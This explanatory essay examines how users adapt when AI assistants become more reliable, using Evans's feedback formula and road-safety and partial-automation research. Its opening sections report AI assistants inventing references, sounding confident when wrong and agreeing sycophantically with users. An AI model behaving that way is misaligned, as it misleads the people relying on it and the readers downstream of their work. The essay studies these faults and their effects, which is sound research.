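# How users adapt to known flaws in AI assistants, and how to measure the net effect on safety

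## What adapting to a flawed assistant means, and why it changes the value of a fix

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. They run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in an enormous body of writing, and some of what they generate is wrong. Many regular users know this, so they check the assistant's answers, avoid using it for certain jobs, or stop using it. When the assistant improves, they may change their habits again. These changes are called behavioural adaptation, a term from road safety, where researchers noticed long ago that people drive differently once a car or a road becomes safer. Any estimate of how much harm a fix will prevent has to account for behavioural adaptation, because the harm depends on what users do after the assistant is fixed.

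Suppose a researcher asks an assistant for a hundred references, and ten of them are invented. The researcher looks up all hundred and catches nine of the ten, so one invented reference ends up in the published paper. A new version of the assistant invents only four per hundred. If the researcher checked as carefully as before, an average of 0.4 would be published. But the researcher notices that the references are now nearly always real and stops looking them up, so all four are published. That is four times as many as before, even though the assistant invents fewer than half as many.

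Those numbers are made up, but many invented references do get published. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and compared the share they could not find with the share from before language models were widely used. From the excess, they estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, across four collections that hold only part of the scientific literature. Many papers had a few each, and Zhao and colleagues think it plausible that authors adopt some of a model's suggestions without fully vetting them. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, and they suggest that the arrival of assistants with web search may explain the delay. If so, the total rose as the tools for finding references improved. The audit covers papers and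 not the people writing them, so it cannot distinguish authors who relaxed their checks from authors who never made any. It does show that the author's own check is important, because later review misses most invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv passed moderation, and 85.3% of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the journal version.

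### The known flaws

A known flaw is a recurring fault of an assistant that users have seen or heard about. The most familiar is invention, often called hallucination, which has become rarer but hasn't gone away. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early test by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and its successor, GPT-4, fabricated 18%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that thirteen models in a later benchmark still invented between 14% and 95% of their references. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records substantially fewer errors for that model than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In September, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) described research in which leading models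 failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. These figures are not general error rates, because each depends on the questions someone chose to ask, and OpenAI warns that its flagged conversations are much harder than ordinary traffic.

Assistants also tend to sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, they got misinformation back, both before and after publishing their own articles on the subject. Ability is uneven too, so an assistant may do something an expert would find hard and then fail at something that looks easy. It varies even within one kind of task. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 4.0% of the web addresses Claude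 Sonnet 4.5 cited in mathematics did not work, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Finally, assistants agree too readily with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic described it as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that description does not include a rate.

These flaws make one another harder to spot. A false claim is harder to notice than a dead link when it is stated confidently, cites a real page and matches what the reader already believed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* identifies convincing errors as the problem and raises the possibility that people will stop checking altogether once assistants are accurate often enough.

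### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an assistant's output, for example by running its code or taking a tablet it recommends. Trust is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well. Trust makes people more likely to rely on an assistant, but so do deadlines and heavy workloads. A lawyer who thinks poorly of an assistant may still paste in its summary because a filing is due in the morning. A colleague may think highly of it and still look up every case because the firm insists. A survey of how far people trust an assistant therefore doesn't measure what they do with its answers.

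Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and it results in an undetected error, which is a wrong output that the user accepts and acts on. (Ibrahim and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for handing the assistant a decision that should have stayed with a person.) Under-reliance is rejecting output that would have been right and useful, or never asking for it. It can also do harm. For example, a doctor who ignores an assistant's warnings after seeing it invent a drug interaction will eventually ignore a true warning.

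Ideally, users would rely on an assistant selectively, using it where it is dependable and checking its answers or abstaining where it is not. Ibrahim and colleagues call something close to this "appropriate reliance", and they stress that it requires avoiding both over-reliance and under-reliance. A user could avoid under-reliance just by accepting every answer, or over-reliance by rejecting every answer. The share of answers that users accept is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know which answers were right.

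It can be reasonable to check an assistant less after it improves, because checks take time and each one catches less as errors become rarer. Whether a user has cut back too far depends on how many errors remain, how serious they are, and whether the user dropped checks only where the assistant improved or everywhere. Because the assistant's abilities are uneven, users are likely to drop checks in the wrong places. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people had difficulty generalising from a model's successes and failures in one domain to its performance in another.

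### What users can change

The most basic choice is whether to use the assistant at all. People can use it more even as they become less confident in their ability to check its answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, over three survey waves, the share of participants using AI daily rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. Confidence is not the same as checking, and people who feel less sure of their checks may be judging themselves more accurately than before. Still, these opposite trends are reason enough to measure use and checking separately.

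Users also choose which tasks to give the assistant. Their exposure depends on how often they use it and how serious those tasks are. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous version on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim*, a blog post on the announcement, warns firms in regulated industries against concluding that they can give the model more work because it makes half as many errors. Even if employees kept checking answers exactly as before, a firm that doubled its use for the same kinds of question would get about as many hallucinated claims as it did with the previous version, and a firm that moved on to more serious questions could be worse off.

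The third choice is how closely to check, which is the one the researcher with the references got wrong. Reliability is only one influence on this choice. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Double-checking can also use up the time the assistant saved. People may therefore check less for reasons unrelated to any fix, and a comparison of behaviour before and after a fix will include the effects of those reasons too.

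Users can also adapt by changing how they phrase requests, which is the easiest adaptation to overlook. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* summarises research on references in economics, which found that GPT-3.5 became less reliable as prompts grew more specialised. A user who learns this can ask a broad question and do the narrow search by hand. Users who know that assistants tend to agree with them can also leave their own opinions out of their questions. These habits reduce errors before any checking begins, but users may well drop them when they hear that the flaw is fixed.

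### Evans's formula

Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, found a compact way to write down the gap between what a safety measure ought to do and what it does. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) he relates the two by a single number, f, which he calls the feedback parameter:

actual effect = (1 + f) × expected effect

The expected effect of a measure is the change in harm it would bring if everyone behaved as before. Evans gives the example of a redesigned guardrail that engineers estimate makes a driver 10% less likely to die on hitting it. The actual effect is the change in harm once people have adapted. Evans distinguishes five cases, shown below for a fix with an expected effect of 10% less harm. The values of f are examples.

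| Feedback parameter | What the users' response does | Actual effect, where 10% less harm was expected |
|---|---|---|
| f above 0 | Adds to the benefit | More than 10% less harm (15% less at f = 0.5) |
| f = 0 | Nothing | 10% less harm |
| f between −1 and 0 | Eats up part of the benefit | Some reduction, but under 10% (6% at f = −0.4) |
| f = −1 | Cancels the benefit | No change |
| f below −1 | Outweighs the benefit | More harm than before (5% more at f = −1.5) |

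The researcher who stopped looking up references belongs in the bottom row. The top row could apply if a new version of an assistant marked uncertain references. The marks might remind people to check references in general, which might lead them to catch errors among the unmarked ones too.

Evans thought it extremely unlikely that f would be exactly zero for any measure that people know about. f is very close to zero when most people don't know that anything has changed. No one can show that f is exactly −1 either, because a study that finds no effect shows only that any effect is smaller than the study could detect. The formula also covers changes for the worse. If an update made an assistant cheaper and less accurate, and users noticed and took more care, f would lie between −1 and 0, and harm would grow by less than expected from the error rate alone.

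In *Measures to improve traffic safety*, Evans (2004) calls the assumption that f is zero the "naive model". Published figures on improvements to assistants usually describe only the expected effect, because no users take part in the tests. Rao and colleagues, for instance, gave three models a tool for checking whether web addresses work, and the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. That is a large improvement in the output, but its effect on readers depends on how they treat links that work. Rao and colleagues tested whether the addresses led anywhere, and left for separate study the cases where a quotation does not appear on the cited page. Readers who had learned from dead links to be wary now meet hardly any, and may take a working link as proof of the sentence it follows.

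A 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman shows adaptation on a scale small enough to measure. They used two private roads that crossed at right angles. A car approached along one at constant speed, while the subject sat in a stationary car on the other and judged the last moment when they could still cross in front of it. The experimenters could set the subject's car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Each subject alternated between the two settings and made several standing starts before every series to learn how the car would respond.

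The better acceleration would have given subjects 0.50 seconds of extra safety margin if they had pulled out at the same moment as before. Instead, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so their margin grew by only 0.13 seconds. If we use the margin to measure safety, the expected effect is 0.50, the actual effect is 0.13, and f is 0.13 / 0.50 − 1, or about −0.74. Drivers gave up about three-quarters of the added safety to cross sooner. Evans gave no value for f and placed it only between −1 and 0. His caution is sensible because a margin in seconds is not a crash rate, and losing a tenth of a second matters far more when the gap is already tight.

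Participants in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) also adapted to a more reliable assistant. They pumped up balloons that could burst, with help from automation whose reliability the experimenters varied. They took more risk, measured by the number of pumps, when the automation was more reliable, but the number of burst balloons did not change significantly. Showing that a fix has failed therefore requires measuring the harm as well as the change in behaviour.

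Evans chose the word "feedback" deliberately. The usual term was risk compensation, the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, as Hedlund put it in a review for the journal *Injury Prevention*. Evans objected that the term assumes a direction, although some measures had done more good than expected and others had done outright damage. His stronger objection was that it assumes a cause, because it implies that people notice a lower risk and respond by taking more of it, when researchers have observed only a difference between two numbers. He wanted researchers to organize the observations before explaining them. The same approach suits research on AI assistants. The researcher who stopped looking up references may have weighed the risk and accepted it, but may equally have been bored or short of time, or have had a supervisor who never asked. The value of f would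 be the same in each case, but a warning about the remaining errors might change the mind of someone who had misjudged the risk and would do little for someone who had no time to check.

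## Predicting adaptation: what road-safety measures show

Evans concluded in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that researchers can determine the feedback parameter, f, only once a measure is in use, and then usually with great difficulty. But he also thought that past measures had followed patterns regular enough to guide a forecast. Researchers have studied how people responded to dozens of changes to cars and roads that should have saved lives. Drivers' responses offset much of the benefit of some measures and almost none of the benefit of others, so a forecast for an AI assistant depends on which of these measures the change to the assistant resembles.

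### The theories of complete compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman made the boldest early claim, that drivers had almost completely offset the benefit of safer cars. From the mid-1960s, the United States required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) used death rates from before the rules to project deaths without them, allowing for income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other influences. The actual death toll was no lower than the projection. He concluded that some car occupants had been saved, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more nonfatal accidents.

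In Peltzman's explanation, drivers weigh staying alive against arriving sooner or enjoying the drive. He called the speed and recklessness involved "driving intensity". When a car protects its occupants better, driving intensity is less dangerous to them, so drivers choose more of it, much as people may heat their homes more when fuel gets cheaper. They can do this and still end up safer than before. The theory predicts some offset but not its size, so the finding that the offset was nearly complete came from the data. The theory also makes a testable prediction about who gets hurt. Pedestrians and cyclists have no belts or padding, so if drivers go faster, deaths should shift from people in cars to people outside them.

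The projection is the weak point, because any influence the model leaves out ends up in the gap between the projected and the real death toll. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data, found the conclusions unwarranted, and cited evidence Peltzman had not considered that the standards did reduce deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added several influences, including car weight, trucks' share of miles driven, and the shares of driving on rural roads and limited-access highways. They still found some offsetting, with extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel the lives saved in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated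 the basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham's results do support the milder claim in Peltzman's companion monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), that the evidence is broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, people keep comparing the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, which he calls the target level, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. If better brakes make driving feel safer, drivers take more risk until they are back at the target. In this theory, safety improves for good only if something lowers the target, such as rewards for drivers who haven't crashed.

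Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, recounts the standard example. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply, supposedly because drivers felt at greater risk and took more care. Within a year, accident rates were back at their old level. Ward and Wilde (1996) saw something similar at an unguarded railway crossing. Once drivers had a clearer view along the track, they approached faster, and there was no demonstrable net gain in safety. Drivers at an unaltered crossing didn't change their behaviour.

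Both examples can be explained without a target level of risk. Drivers may take care in an unfamiliar situation until it becomes familiar, and one railway crossing can't show that people compensate fully everywhere. Wilde doesn't explain in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it, and without a measurement the theory fits any result. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, summarises this objection by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. An unchanged number of accidents matches the theory's prediction, and if the number falls, a defender can say that the target must have changed.

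Evans thought the data had settled the matter. The US road death rate per mile was more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's target is a risk per hour, and the choice of denominator is debated separately, but Evans saw no reasonable conversion that would bring the 1921 and 1988 rates close together. Other critics have judged the evidence for large offsets weak overall. They also object that the theory lumps together very different measures and doesn't account for how hard it is for people to learn how much safer a new device has made them. Most researchers accept that road users adapt to some measures, but they disagree about the amount of adaptation, which varies by measure.

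### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes are the best-documented case of a safety measure falling short of its predicted benefit. The system rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes so the wheels don't lock, which lets the driver keep steering and usually shortens the stopping distance on wet roads. A German researcher used the crash records of cars without antilock brakes to predict that putting them in every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

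People who buy cars with antilock brakes may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is not a fair test of this prediction. Data from German insurers showed higher crash rates for cars with antilock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen them. A team in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. The two groups did not differ in crashes overall, but the drivers with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and in one later year of records they had more in slippery conditions. According to Vrolix, they also drove faster, took sharper turns, kept less accurately to their lanes and created more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The team attributed some of this to drivers paying less attention because they felt safer, and some to drivers overestimating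 what the brakes could do.

Because assignment was random, the brakes probably caused these differences. For the number of crashes, f was about −1. Evans judged the extra crashes less severe than the ones the brakes had prevented, which would put f for total harm somewhat above −1, but the later year of records showed no difference in severity. Taxi drivers may not be typical. They drive all day, so they learn quickly what a car can do, and they often earn more by arriving sooner.

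For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed 213 taxis in Oslo on the way to the airport and matched the video to questionnaires that the drivers filled in when they arrived. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others, which makes the gap about ten metres shorter at 60 kilometres an hour. There was no difference in speed, but traffic was dense and drivers may not have been able to choose their speed. Airbags did not affect the gap, as the researchers had expected, because an airbag does nothing until there is a crash. The drivers weren't randomly assigned to their taxis, so this is weaker evidence than the Munich experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

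Drivers' knowledge of antilock brakes also seems to matter. Vrolix also describes a Canadian experiment with 81 people, in which those who had seen the extra control the brakes give went faster round a curve, accelerated harder and pressed the brake pedal harder than those who hadn't. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a test-track study in which drivers who had practised with the brakes on wet surfaces chose to go slightly faster, and their emergency stopping distance was the same as with standard brakes.

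Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* uses crash records from five American states to study seven General Motors models that didn't offer antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. Buyers of a given model year therefore couldn't choose whether to have them. The newer cars had a 10% lower risk of crashing on wet roads relative to dry ones, but a 39% higher relative risk of rolling over. On wet roads, they were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

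That last figure may have nothing to do with risk-taking. When a car stops sooner, a following driver with worse brakes has more trouble avoiding it. The benefit of a device can therefore fall short of expectations even if its users behave exactly as before, and f will include that shortfall too.

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, later analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found that antilock brakes had close to zero net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, which cancelled out reductions in other types. Automotive Fleet's *ABS Reduces Crashes by 8% in Light Trucks* reports that the overall crash rate did fall, by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks. Earlier government studies had found more deaths in cars with the brakes, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). The later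 results may be better partly because the samples were larger, but drivers may also have learned to use the brakes better. The data begin in 1995, when public campaigns on correct use began. In one of the first accidents involving the brakes, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the pedal vibrate and lifted his foot. Mistakes like his may explain some of the early shortfall, and better instructions can correct such mistakes more easily than they can stop drivers from choosing to go faster.

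Comparing the 6% fall in car crashes with the German forecast of 10 to 15% gives an f between −0.4 and −0.6. For fatal crashes, f is about −1. Both figures are rough, because the forecast was for severe crashes in another country. They still illustrate why one value of f may not be enough for a fix, since users can keep much of the benefit as measured by minor harm but lose all of it as measured by deaths.

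### Seat belts and airbags

A seat belt changes what happens to a car's occupants in a crash but not how the car handles, and most studies of driving behaviour have found little response to it. Researchers observed drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland made belts compulsory. They measured speeds, following distances, the gaps drivers accepted when turning and their reactions to yellow lights, and found no sign that Newfoundland's drivers had begun taking more risk. In England, drivers took sharp curves more slowly eight to nine months after a belt law than they had a year earlier. Women, but not men, drove faster on one type of straight road.

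Evans used evidence of this kind, together with death rates, to estimate that f for compulsory belts was between −0.1 and 0.2. He suggested that f could be positive because fastening a belt reminds people that they might crash. He argued more generally that people respond far more to how likely an unpleasant outcome is than to how unpleasant it would be. For example, a likely $20 fine slows drivers down more than a remote chance of death does.

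Two experiments are exceptions. In a go-kart experiment, Streff and Geller found that people who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. Janssen found that Dutch drivers who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when they had to wear them, and were still adapting in a follow-up study. In both experiments, the people who adapted had gone from driving without a belt to driving with one. A comparison between a group that has always had a safety device and a group that never has could miss an effect like this.

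The evidence on people outside the car is harder to reconcile. After Britain's belt law of 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23%, while deaths had risen by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Peltzman's theory predicts this shift, but Harvey and Durbin left open whether other factors were responsible. By contrast, *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) used American state data from 1985 to 2002 and found that belt laws and higher belt use were associated with greater safety for people outside cars as well as inside.

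Researchers disagree even about how much seat belts protect the wearer. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) compare estimates from crash tests and police records, which put the reduction in deaths at 40 to 60%, with studies of whole states, which put it at about 10%. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of having a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Researchers can estimate the second factor from crash data alone, but not whether belts change the first. Careful people are also more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective than they are. Maheshri and Winston therefore trust the lower figure.

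Taken at face value, a 10% reduction where crash tests implied 45% would make f about −0.8, far outside Evans's range. But Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities. They note that American belt use rose from roughly 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while deaths fell by only about 2%. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk by 45% and nobody drove differently, deaths would still have fallen by only about 14%, because most people already wore belts. The expected fall would be smaller still if the people who continued to refuse belts were the most dangerous drivers. Adaptation or any other change in American driving over those 23 years could explain the rest of the gap. Anyone calculating f has to estimate the expected effect for the same population as the actual effect, counting only the people whose situation the measure changes.

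A study can easily appear to find full compensation, as research on airbags shows. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years, during which 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on accidents or their severity. The researchers inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips, but they had no data on how fast anyone drove. Airbags aren't meant to prevent collisions, so we would expect the number of collisions to stay the same even if nobody had adapted. Engineers had expected first-generation airbags to reduce the risk of injury by 20%, but the sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injury or worse, too few to detect an improvement of that size.

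### Studded tyres, street lights and painted crosswalks

Drivers can feel the extra grip of studded tyres in every icy bend. Rumar and colleagues (1976) secretly measured the speeds of Swedish drivers on a curve. Drivers with studded tyres went faster than those with ordinary tyres, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip, so they were still less likely to skid. In Evans's formula, f was between −1 and 0.

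Street lighting had a similar result on a Norwegian road, where researchers recorded the speeds of more than 273,000 vehicles before and after the lights were installed. Drivers went faster and reported being somewhat less alert. Video of cars drifting within their lanes supported these reports. According to Vrolix, lighting still prevents far more accidents than this adaptation causes. The drop in attention is particularly relevant to AI assistants, because users who stop checking are also saving attention, which is much harder to observe than speed.

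Painted crosswalks are the most famous road-safety measure that may have done harm. In San Diego, Herms (1972) counted pedestrian accidents over five years at 400 marked crosswalks and 400 unmarked ones. Cars hit 177 people at the marked crosswalks, killing 18, and 31 at the unmarked ones, killing three. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the accident rate per user was still about twice as high there. Evans called the study well executed and thought the paint had given pedestrians a sense of security without making drivers more careful.

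Herms had counted accidents, though, and a feeling of security was only one possible explanation for them. Cities may also have painted crosswalks where crossing was already more dangerous. A larger study by Zegeer and colleagues (2002) compared 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked crossings in 30 cities, adjusting for the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles. On two-lane roads, marking a crosswalk made no significant difference. On roads with more lanes and over 10,000 vehicles a day, marked crosswalks had a higher accident rate, and the difference grew as traffic increased. The biggest difference was in accidents where one driver stops for a pedestrian and a car in the next lane doesn't. Pedestrians at a marked crosswalk may be less likely to look for a second car once the first has stopped, but the stopped car also blocks the view, so carelessness may explain only part of the harm.

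### Devices that drivers rarely notice

Evans knew of no case in which road users had measurably responded to a safety change they couldn't see. His example of such a change was the side-guard beam, a steel bar inside a car door that most drivers don't know is there.

Some newer devices are nearly as hard to notice because they act only in emergencies. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, and automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. A careful driver might go years without triggering either. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* cites recent research by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for property damage. Cars that combined it with several other features, such as lane departure prevention and rear braking,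 had up to 39% fewer. A 2022 analysis by that institute's parent organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that emergency braking reduced crashes with pedestrians by 27%, although it worked less well at night.

These figures come from cars on real roads, so they already include any adaptation, and drivers evidently haven't cancelled the benefit. We can't calculate f from them, because there is no expected effect to compare them with. Drivers could have offset a quarter of the benefit of emergency braking without anyone noticing.

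A safety device goes unnoticed only until people start testing it or relying on it. Evans recalled that he was at greatest risk of a rear-end collision while riding in a car that was demonstrating an experimental radar brake designed to prevent such collisions. A driver who expects the car to stop by itself has a reason to brake late. This problem is more serious in self-steering cars, because their drivers notice the automation all the time.

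### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund organised results like these into four conditions. As Vrolix sets them out, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if any one of the following is missing:

- **Visibility.** People notice the measure, especially through direct feedback such as the feel of the brakes.
- **Effect.** It changes how they do the task, how they feel about it or how much risk they perceive.
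- **Motive.** They have something to gain by behaving differently, such as time.
- **Control.** They have room to change, because nobody supervises them closely. Drivers usually have plenty, since the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely.

Elvik adds that people adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that only make injuries less severe, and more to large improvements than to small ones.

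The table below applies the four conditions to each measure and then to two changes in an AI assistant: a cut in its error rate that the developer doesn't mention, and the same cut with an announcement. The scores are judgements and not Hedlund's own. Most of the road-safety results were known before anyone assigned these scores, so their agreement with the scores is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. **The last two rows are predictions, not findings.**

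| Measure | Visible? | Affects the person? | Motive to change? | Room to change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Large offset; complete for fatal crashes |
| Studded tyres | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Partial offset |
| Seat belts | Yes | Slightly | Weak | Yes | Little change in driving; effect on others disputed |
| Airbags | Slightly | Slightly | Weak | Yes | No change in following distance in Oslo |
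| Painted crosswalks | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Yes | More harm on busy multi-lane roads; no difference on two-lane roads |
| Stability control | Slightly | Rarely | Moderate | Yes | Little offset expected |
| Emergency braking | Slightly | Rarely | Moderate | Yes | Clear net benefit; f unknown |
| AI assistant, silent cut in errors | Not at first | Gradually | Strong | Usually | **Prediction:** f near 0 at first, then falling |
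| AI assistant, advertised cut in errors | Yes | Yes | Strong | Usually | **Prediction:** f below 0 from the start |

The two AI cases differ in how visible the change is to users. An improved brake feels different the first time a driver presses the pedal, but an assistant that makes fewer mistakes produces answers that look just like the old ones. Users can notice a silent improvement only by finding fewer errors over time. For example, suppose the researcher's assistant used to invent ten references in a hundred and now invents four. In a batch of twenty, the chance of finding no invented references was about 12% before the fix and is about 44% after it. The researcher can therefore learn very little from one clean batch, but will find a year of cleaner batches hard to ignore. People who check often will notice first, and they also have the most checking to give up. Those who never check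 won't see a difference, though they might hear about it from colleagues.

An announcement reaches everyone at once, so it can change the behaviour of people who have never caught an error, including those who had avoided the assistant for serious work and now decide to try it. The Canadian brake experiment supports this prediction, since people drove harder after seeing what the brakes could do. An announcement may also make users expect more than the fix delivers. If a developer reports fewer errors on medical and legal questions, some users will probably become less careful about other subjects too.

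The other conditions are much the same for both versions. The motive to check less is strong, because users notice the effort of every check, while an error they miss may never affect them. It often harms someone else, such as the reader of a paper with an invented reference, much like the pedestrians in Peltzman's account. Room to change depends on the setting. A person using an assistant at home can stop checking at any time, while an employee whose firm samples and audits the work has less freedom, so f should be closer to zero at that firm.

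Under Elvik's distinction, the assistant is also closer to brakes than to seat belts, because a lower error rate prevents accidents instead of softening them. Adaptation to an assistant could be worse, however, because a user who accepts an invented reference usually gets no warning that they have relaxed too far, while a driver who follows too closely has near misses that can prompt more care.

Users wouldn't have to check much less carefully to cancel a fix. The researcher used to catch nine of the ten invented references, so one got through. With four invented references, one still gets through if the researcher catches three. A fall in the share caught from 90% to 75% would therefore cancel the benefit of a 60% cut in invented references, and any further fall would put f below −1.

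## Supervising imperfect automation: what partly automated cars show

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver mostly watches the road and must take over when the system can't cope. This is much closer to using an AI assistant than driving with antilock brakes is, because the machine does the task, usually well, and a person has to catch its failures. In the example of the invented references, the result depended on how much less the researcher checked as errors became rarer. Researchers have recorded a similar decline in checking among drivers of partly automated cars.

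Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with lane centring, which steers. It was available on more than half of new models in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS (2024). It works continuously while switched on, unlike emergency braking, which drivers seldom notice. It also meets all of Hedlund's conditions for adaptation, because drivers can see it working, it changes what they have to do, it frees their attention for other things, and there is usually nobody in the car to stop them.

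Partly automated cars leave drivers to monitor the system, which people do badly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites decades of research from several industries in which people struggled to stay alert while monitoring automation. Knowing a system's limits isn't enough to keep drivers attentive, because they revise their view of the system as they use it. After enough uneventful miles on straight, quiet roads, they learn that they don't need to watch there, and they may be looking elsewhere when the system eventually fails.

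### A month with a Volvo

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied this by giving volunteers a partly automated car for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video.)

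IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a later study of 29 volunteers. Ten drove the Volvo before any software updates, ten after an update to the lane centring, and nine after a further update to the reminders to pay attention. All three versions required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers recorded how often people ate, groomed themselves, used electronics or did anything else that occupied their eyes and hands, and compared highway driving with and without Pilot Assist.

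All three groups were more distracted with the system on, however much or little they used it. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group didn't get worse, but in both halves its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

It is unclear whether the better software made the third group careless, because the researchers had also changed whom they recruited. After the second group, they accepted only people who did a lot of highway driving, where Pilot Assist works best. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that this may explain why the third group was so distracted from the start, and Reagan said the team couldn't be sure that the differences between groups had anything to do with the software.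 With nine or ten people in each group, a few unusual drivers could also have made a large difference. NTSB nonetheless cites the study as evidence that later systems, which steer for longer without interruption, lead to considerably more distraction than earlier ones from the same manufacturer.

Drivers may have relaxed because the software had improved or because they used it mostly on roads where it worked well, and both explanations are relevant to AI assistants. Someone who gives an assistant only the tasks it does well is relying on it selectively, which is sensible, but they will seldom see it fail.

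The comparison between driving with and without the system has its own weakness, because drivers chose when to switch it on. Some may have switched it on because they wanted to eat. If they would otherwise have eaten while driving unassisted, the system affected the timing of their distraction more than the amount. The increase over the month in the first two groups is harder to explain this way, although drivers may have gradually learned to put off distracting activities until Pilot Assist was on.

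### Learning the rule of a safeguard

The second month-long study looked at how people respond to a safeguard against inattention. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, a message and a flashing blue light prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could stop the reminder by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. If the driver did none of these, the warnings became louder and more insistent. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop, and the driver couldn't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

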